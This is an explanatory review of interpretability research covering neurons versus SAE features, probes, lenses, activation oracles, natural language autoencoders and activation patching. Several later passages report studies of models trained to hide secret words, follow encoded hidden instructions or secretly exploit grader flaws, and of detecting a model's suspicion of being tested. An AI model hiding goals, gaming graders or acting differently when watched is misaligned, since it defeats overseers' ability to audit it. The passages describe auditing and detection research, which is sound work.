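By 2025 most work on tracing computations through language models used SAE features or related features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argued that the field had given up on neurons after an unfair comparison. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the outputs of MLP layers instead of with neurons. An MLP layer produces its output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a second matrix of weights, so each coordinate of the output mixes contributions from all the neurons.

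They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with sentences whose verb has to agree with the subject. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". From 300 such pairs, the team estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the top-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. They then measured how much of the preference survived on 40 new pairs:

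faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, measured for the kept neurons (C), the whole model (M) and the model with every unit set to its average (∅). A faithfulness of 1 means that the kept neurons fully reproduce the whole model's preference.

Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those built from SAE features. The team closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's contribution, after which about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own parts, while an SAE leaves an error term that nobody can interpret.

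The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their automatic method picked out 257 neurons. By hand, they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The "state" group was the exception, since no adjustment to it changed the top answer. The resulting diagram is tidy partly because the researchers selected the neurons by hand, but the interventions are evidence that most of the labels fit.

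### Cammarata's essay and the car circuit

The dispute intensified in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. He had helped find that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah traced a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog detectors in the next. They concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it from the right combination of them.

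Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. In the three-feature example, this would be like finding the directions 120 degrees apart but nothing that ever took a dot product with them. The dog neurons would contain car information, but it wouldn't be stored there for any use. He attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation and composition, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Without its best example, the hypothesis has less direct support than many people had assumed, though it isn't refuted.

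His experiments on network size are a stronger argument. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture and retrained the network at the same size on the same data, and he counts 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together, the small versions should have been the most polysemantic, but their neurons instead covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a large one had several specialised neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), however, had reported that SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons in the original network into cleaner parts. The findings could both be true, since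 a neuron's separable parts may still be related.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that has learned one thing starts responding to related things as training continues. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination baffling.

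Cammarata's headline estimate is for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Like many recent models, it uses neurons that multiply two quantities, so an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata calls the two signs "poles" and judges them separately. Preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting by poles raises the total, because a neuron with one meaning for each sign counts as two poles with one job each. Still, the results are far better than in 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14.

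Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, so including weaker activations raises the number of "jobs". One Titanic neuron that appeared to have unrelated jobs was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The automatic tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata includes an overall score mainly because early readers wanted one, and warns against relying on it heavily.

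### Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more systematically. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which suggests that most of the weak activations contribute little. If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen by 0.058, equivalent to giving the correct token about 6% less probability on average.

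The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use it, and grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare tornado mode, perhaps because both words end in "-ado". The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

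AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. In detection, one of the team's several checks, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as loose as "American places" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most of it, but not from a passage about Utah, which would be a harder test.

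Simulation is a harder test of a description, because it requires predicting the strength of the activation at each token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting back activations simulated from the neuron's description repairs part of the damage. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, but only for strong activations. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if their descriptions were badly wrong.

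Cammarata and his co-authors on this paper work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* describes its business as techniques for understanding, auditing and editing networks. Goodfire benefits if people believe networks are readable, but it has less obvious reason to prefer neurons to SAEs, since the same page credits it with breakthroughs in resolving superposition using SAEs. Transluce, the research group that reported the neuron circuits in Llama, had reached a compatible result before either Goodfire publication appeared.

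### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most labels for neurons describe what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied neurons' outputs instead. When a neuron is active, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It seems polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases the vector it adds promotes the token "John", which its automatic description doesn't mention.

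Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when they moved it to a different layer. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Building explanations from vectors still leaves a labelling problem, since somebody has to decide which concept each vector represents. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, notes that explanations of a neuron's effect on the output will need to be tested differently from explanations of its inputs.

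The "John" neuron also shows how researchers can agree on how a neuron behaves but disagree about whether to count it as having one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning: whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or resists splitting into smaller parts. A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron does badly on the coherent-inputs test and well on the causal-role test, so whether it is counted depends on which test is used.

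Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is greater. In GPT-3, for example, 4.7 million MLP neurons all write to a stream of only 12,288 numbers per token. Within MLP layers, she expects interference to cause too much noise, and doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into parts and found fewer active parts than there were MLP neurons. That evidence depends on the method having found all the parts. Turner and colleagues, writing three months earlier, still assumed that neurons are polysemantic, each contributing to several features.

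### How many neurons does a prediction need?

The sparsity figures from Goodfire's paper all came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. The results for four families of ordinary, or dense, models were as follows:

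| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, so the larger models are sparser in Goodfire's sense. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose, and that number matters more than the share to anyone who has to read the explanation. The difference between families is partly due to the sizes tested, because the Gemma models span a hundredfold range and the Granite models only a fourfold one.

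These counts are far higher than the 200 neurons that sufficed for subject-verb agreement, but the experiments measured different things. Arora and colleagues needed only to preserve a preference between two forms of a verb, and they left the other neurons at their averages. The test on 23 models zeroed the other neurons and required each model to keep predicting all kinds of text nearly as well as before. A few hundred neurons may be enough to explain one narrow choice even if a whole model needs hundreds of thousands per token.

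Goodfire's own figure also depended on which neurons were counted. Its model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the proportion kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of within each layer, reduced the proportion needed to 12%, which is still sparse but less so than the published figure.

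Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. If the router sends an expert mostly similar tokens, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model. That model's router depends much less on which token it is handling, so the explanation may not apply there.

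In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones. These include patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, random gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and "glitch tokens", rare strings that make models behave oddly. A neuron's label may be accurate on ordinary web text but wrong on the inputs where people most need an explanation.

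Understanding individual neurons might not be enough to explain complex behaviour. Perfect labels for all 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 uses for a token would give us a very long list that doesn't show how the neurons jointly produce an answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so researchers need principled ways to group them.

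Individual neurons may be useful units for some purposes, even when nobody can explain the whole computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

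### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how to use the word "concept". Experiments can't resolve that, but they could make it matter less if researchers fixed the activation threshold and the criterion for having one meaning before looking at any neurons. The labellers should not know whether they are judging a neuron, an SAE feature, a principal component or a random direction, and they should have to distinguish text about Colorado from text about Utah as well as from random text. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% figure, which could use this design.

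Superposition needs a different test, because a neuron can look clean or messy for other reasons. Researchers would have to find a feature that a group of neurons represents jointly, show that later neurons respond to that particular combination, and show that disrupting it changes the output as predicted. One well-documented case would provide the evidence for superposition that the car circuit no longer provides. If researchers searched many models and kept finding neurons with related offshoots but no such combinations, Cammarata's account would become much more likely for MLP layers, regardless of what happens in the residual stream.

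For complex behaviour, testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should predict the model's actions more accurately than someone could by just reading the prompt. Researchers could apply this standard to both neurons and SAE features by writing down predictions for unfamiliar prompts before running the model.

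## Does a network use the information that researchers can read from it?

Whatever units researchers choose, they usually begin by asking what information those units carry. A common tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether a language model registers that a film review is positive, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled reviews through the model and records the residual stream at one layer, which gives a vector h for each review. A linear probe then computes

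p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the review is positive. Training adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b but does not change the language model. The score is the probe's accuracy on reviews left out of its training. This accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of the reviews are positive, a probe that always outputs "positive" is 90% accurate.

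High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from a layer, but not that any later layer does extract it. Suppose the small XOR network had a third hidden unit, h3 = x1, whose weight to the output was 0. Without h3, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so even the best probe for x1 gets one of the four cases wrong. With h3, a probe could read x1 perfectly from the hidden layer, but removing h3 would change none of the network's four outputs.

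### Controls for probes

A probe can also compute something that the network has not. No linear probe on the raw inputs x1 and x2 can get all four XOR cases right, but a probe with two hidden units can, because it can learn to compute XOR itself. Its perfect score would suggest that the inputs already "represent" XOR before the network has computed anything. Researchers therefore limit a probe's capacity, usually by keeping it linear, at the risk of missing information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

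Random labels help to reveal how much a probe has memorised. Suppose a probe for parts of speech is right 95% of the time. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "cat" is always a 3, and trains a second probe of the same design on those labels. The network was not trained on these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it scores 90%, the original 95% is weak evidence about grammar. Probing a copy of the network with random weights is a related check.

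Neither control shows whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers erase the information and look for a change in behaviour. If w has length 1, subtracting (w·h)w from h removes everything the probe was reading. The same property may be readable from other directions too, so researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. They also remove the same number of random directions to see how much damage any such removal would do.

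Hu and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that show why researchers need to test whether a network uses the information they can read from it. Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the property it detected mattered to the model's behaviour. These results are perhaps unsurprising in a transformer, because information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

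The same question arises in research on human vision. Researchers can decode the category of the object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but Grootswagers and colleagues found in 2018 that only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. A region can contain information that distinguishes a face from a chair without contributing to the person's decision.

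### Lenses

A probe tests for one property that the researcher chose in advance, whereas a lens produces a ranked list of tokens for any activation. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the residual stream from an intermediate layer, normalises it as the model normally would after the last layer, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to give every token in the vocabulary a score. This assumes that the intermediate layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true late in a model and much less so earlier.

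The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that it matches that prediction so closely that it can obscure intermediate steps. When a question required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model and largely hid "Mars". In the earliest layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its bias term, which is the same for every input.

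Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures effects instead of fitting predictions. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, which here gives how much each coordinate of the final residual stream would change if each coordinate at layer ℓ changed slightly. The researchers computed this at the same token and all later ones, and averaged it over 1,000 text samples to get one matrix J_ℓ per layer. The readout is

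lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The lens's top words are those that the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a word's rank depends only on the dot product of the activation with one fixed direction for that word. The lens is therefore a large set of linear probes, one per token, built without training on labelled examples.

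Averaging also produces errors. Suppose a concept of strength a raises a word's score by ReLU(a − 1), and a exceeds 1 in a quarter of contexts. The slope is 1 in those contexts and 0 in the rest, so the average slope is 0.25. When a = 0.8, the lens gives an effect of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, but the concept doesn't change the word's score.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens shows by swapping concepts. They measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two words, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

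Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken intermediate from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% once the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the lens directions. The model hardly used most of what the probes had picked up when it answered the questions.

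### One fact in four tasks

The same researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever task they set. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
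| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first two kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial, and the other two hardly changed. A researcher who had only read the activations would have found "Spanish" in all four tasks and might have assumed that it had the same function in each. The model must still use the fact that the text is Spanish to continue it in Spanish, but it apparently gets that information from another representation. Researchers therefore have to ask whether a particular representation is used for a particular task.

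Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model lacks information because they can't read it. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although almost no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping character counts had no effect. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap changed the answer to 65.

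### Corrections and replications

Gurnee and colleagues list other limits of their lens. It can represent only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. Some readouts make no sense, and those from the first third of the model are mostly noise.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) argues that the noise in early layers comes partly from the lens, because errors accumulate as the slopes pass back through many layers, and so need not mean that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words. The R-lens treats some of the steps that cause these errors, such as the normalisation factor, as constants when it computes the slopes. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the original Jacobian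 lens first showed it at layer 14. "Japan" could be a mere association with "sushi" that early. However, in a test on 30 questions, removing R-lens directions from the first half of the layers generally reduced accuracy more than removing Jacobian lens directions. The exceptions were two of the smaller models, and on the smallest model the R-lens was no better for reading either.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, which adds a different correction, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. They report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes another improvement, based on a mathematical analysis in which the lens mainly reflects a few concepts that the model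 may express soon.

Independent tests have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, reports that he and two colleagues reproduced the paper's core claims on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of mistakes or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, which Nanda attributes to the questions being too easy. He expects the lens to miss things and raise many false alarms, and considers it better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

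*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the Jacobian lens on Minerva-7B, using prompts where the model held back a correct answer. An answer counted as found if it ranked in the top ten. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens found 25 answers and plain projection found 21. The four extra answers ranked eighth or ninth with the lens and 17th to 21st with plain projection, so a top-20 rule would have removed most of the difference. The automatic verdicts on whether these directions caused the model's answers were unreliable.

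*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a post by a self-described beginner, is weaker evidence against the lens than its title suggests. It scored the lens mainly on predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues had already found it does worse than the other lenses. The post does contain a useful warning about scoring. A stripped-down version of the lens seemed to perform best at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses across 60 prompts consisted of only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas. Common tokens often rank well whatever the activation contains.

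### Asking another model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and after the oracle's second layer they add a recorded activation v to the vector h at each placeholder:

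h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Its roughly one million training examples include questions about hidden instructions given to a model, yes-or-no classification tasks, and guessing the text just before or after the recorded activations.

They tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This was a particularly good test because the words were not in the prompts and the oracle had never trained on activations from these models, so it could hardly have known the words from its own training. In another test, where the models followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.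 On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every competing method, including those that used only the model's text.

On most other questions, an oracle could succeed by reconstructing the surrounding words from the activation and answering from those words alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. The oracle's answers may be correct, but they describe the passage rather than how the model interpreted it. Training can also leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports in oracles that differed only in which model had supplied their training activations.

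An oracle's answer can come from the wording of the question. When a team at Anthropic trained its own oracles, simple rewording of the questions raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. One oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks.

### Turning an activation into text and back

That team, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted descriptions that did not depend on a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that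 lead to a close match. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbaliser produces nonsense if training starts from a plain copy of the model. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, and first trained both halves on these descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to 0.6 to 0.8. The style of Claude's summaries persisted throughout. The team acknowledges that starting this way introduces unknown biases, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also draws attention to it. The verbaliser's account of what a model is "considering" may partly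 reflect the kind of content Claude put in its descriptions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that released NLAs are validated by the same reconstruction score. A description can score highly and still be false. Given a text on Korean history, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a historical source that the text never mentions. A false detail like this can still improve reconstruction by pointing the reconstructor towards Korean history. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

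A description can also score well by copying the input text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens and found that its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full system reached about 0.8. A description that only repeats the input could therefore get much of the score. The paper's other evaluations did not suggest that copying was yet a serious problem.

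Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two halves had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative with training, though sometimes only slightly. One classification score, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the input would probably do well on these tests too.

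Editing a description gives stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA's description indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time and some completions were garbled.

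In a more ambitious test, automated investigators examined a model that its makers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The model had learned of these flaws from an invented Oxford study. NLA descriptions sometimes named the study, although it was not in the prompts or the NLA's training text. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model, so it could have named the study from its own earlier training rather than from the activation. This makes the result harder to interpret than the oracles' secret-word test. The result was useful to the investigators either way, since they were looking for the model's hidden information, but it doesn't establish that the particular activation contained that information.

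### Inferring a mental state from a scan

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), compares activations to neural activity and says that they encode Claude's thoughts. Neuroscientists call inferring a thought from a brain scan reverse inference. This inference can fail even when a brain area is associated with the thought, because the area may also respond to other things. Suppose an area is active in 80% of people who are afraid and 40% of people who are not, and that 20 of 100 volunteers are afraid. The area will be active in 16 frightened people and 32 calm ones, so only a third of the people in whom it is active are afraid.

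Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to make a similar inference when they used NLAs to judge whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, because nobody can observe such a suspicion directly. Their method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing evaluations, so the topic alone had triggered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every case, as it should if the measure tracks suspicion, though several of the differences were within the noise. They recommend using the method to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

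In a brain study, researchers can check a scan against what the volunteer reports. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the Jacobian lens results and the human "workspace", their name for the brain system that makes information available for report. But a model's report is a weaker check on this lens than a volunteer's is on a brain scan. The lens finds directions that make the model say particular words, so some agreement between the lens and what the model says is guaranteed. The two-step questions are a better test because the word that the researchers swap, such as "spider", never appears in the answer.

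## What does changing a part show about its job?

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model tests whether the model uses a piece of information. Researchers run similar experiments on neurons, attention heads and whole layers to find out which ones a behaviour depends on. The simplest is ablation, which removes a part's normal activation. Later layers still require an input from that part, so researchers replace the activation with zeros (zero ablation), its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resample ablation).

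As in the small XOR network, the result depends on what replaces the part. If a head's output along some direction is 10 on the input of interest and averages 8 over all inputs, zero ablation changes it by 10 and mean ablation changes it by 2. Most of the change from zero ablation comes from removing output that is present on nearly every input.

An ablation also doesn't show which information mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a layer could spoil the answer because the layer carries information about the landmark, the language of the text, or the fact that a location comes next. To separate these possibilities, a researcher can use activation patching, which replaces the layer's activation with the one from a second prompt that differs in only one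 respect. The second prompt could be "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark, or an Italian translation, which changes the language.

### Three runs of the same model

Consider the sentence "When John and Mary got to the shop, John gave some milk to", which a good model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. A patching experiment then has three runs:

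1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and software saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the changed sentence.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the changed sentence again, but software overwrites one part's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

A convenient score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. Suppose the score is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

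(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.75

The patch restored three quarters of the difference. Patching every head in turn shows where the model handles whatever differs between the two sentences. The effects need not add up to 1, because a later part's clean activation already reflects the clean activations of earlier parts.

Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which can give different results from copying clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Copying the head's clean output into the corrupted run does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, and only copying the neuron's activation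 restores "Prize". Copying corrupted activations into the clean run spoils the answer at both the head and the neuron, so it finds more of the circuit. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run finds more when either of two parts is enough by itself, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back, while corrupting only one has no effect.

### Estimating effects from a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part, which is slow in a model with millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) writes a part's activation as a in one run and a + δ in the other. With M as the score, the true effect and the estimate are

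Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is the slope at the starting point multiplied by the size of the change, so it is exact only if the score follows a straight line between the two activations.

Attention often responds nonlinearly to a patch, which can make gradient estimates of the patch's effect inaccurate. When an attention head chooses between two tokens, the weight it gives the first is σ(s), where s is the difference between the tokens' attention scores. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. A patch that lowers s to 0 reduces the weight to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5, but the gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.015. A researcher relying on that estimate would overlook the part responsible. *AtP* (2024) found many misses of this kind, especially among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. It addresses the problem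 by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between parts and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. The method still found circuits better than an existing automated method, so poor estimates of effect size can evidently be good enough for deciding which parts to patch properly.

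*When Attribution Patching Lies* identifies the curvature of the score as the main source of error and proposes a correction for it. In the attention example, this correction raises the predicted drop only from 0.015 to 0.059. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) obtained estimates close to the true effect by taking gradients at the midpoint between the two activations. That would give 0.27 here, which is much closer but still only about half the true drop.

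### Choosing the corruption and the score

Patching detects only parts that handle a difference between the two prompts, so the result depends on what the researcher changed. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the sentence about John and Mary, including these:

| Corrupted sentence | What differs from "John and Mary … John gave" |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | The right name and its position |
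| Mary and John … Mary gave | The right name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | Whether any name is repeated |

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) measured how much such choices matter. Other researchers had already identified the heads that the language model GPT-2 small uses for this task, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver, as in the first row of the table, patching missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

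A cruder way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors for its key words. The experiments that traced facts to MLP layers in the middle of a model used this method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL and found the same clear peak around layer 16, but the peak no longer stood out when they swapped the landmark for another one instead. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swaps gave a sharper result than noise. A claim about where a model stores facts is poorly supported if it depends on the type of corruption.

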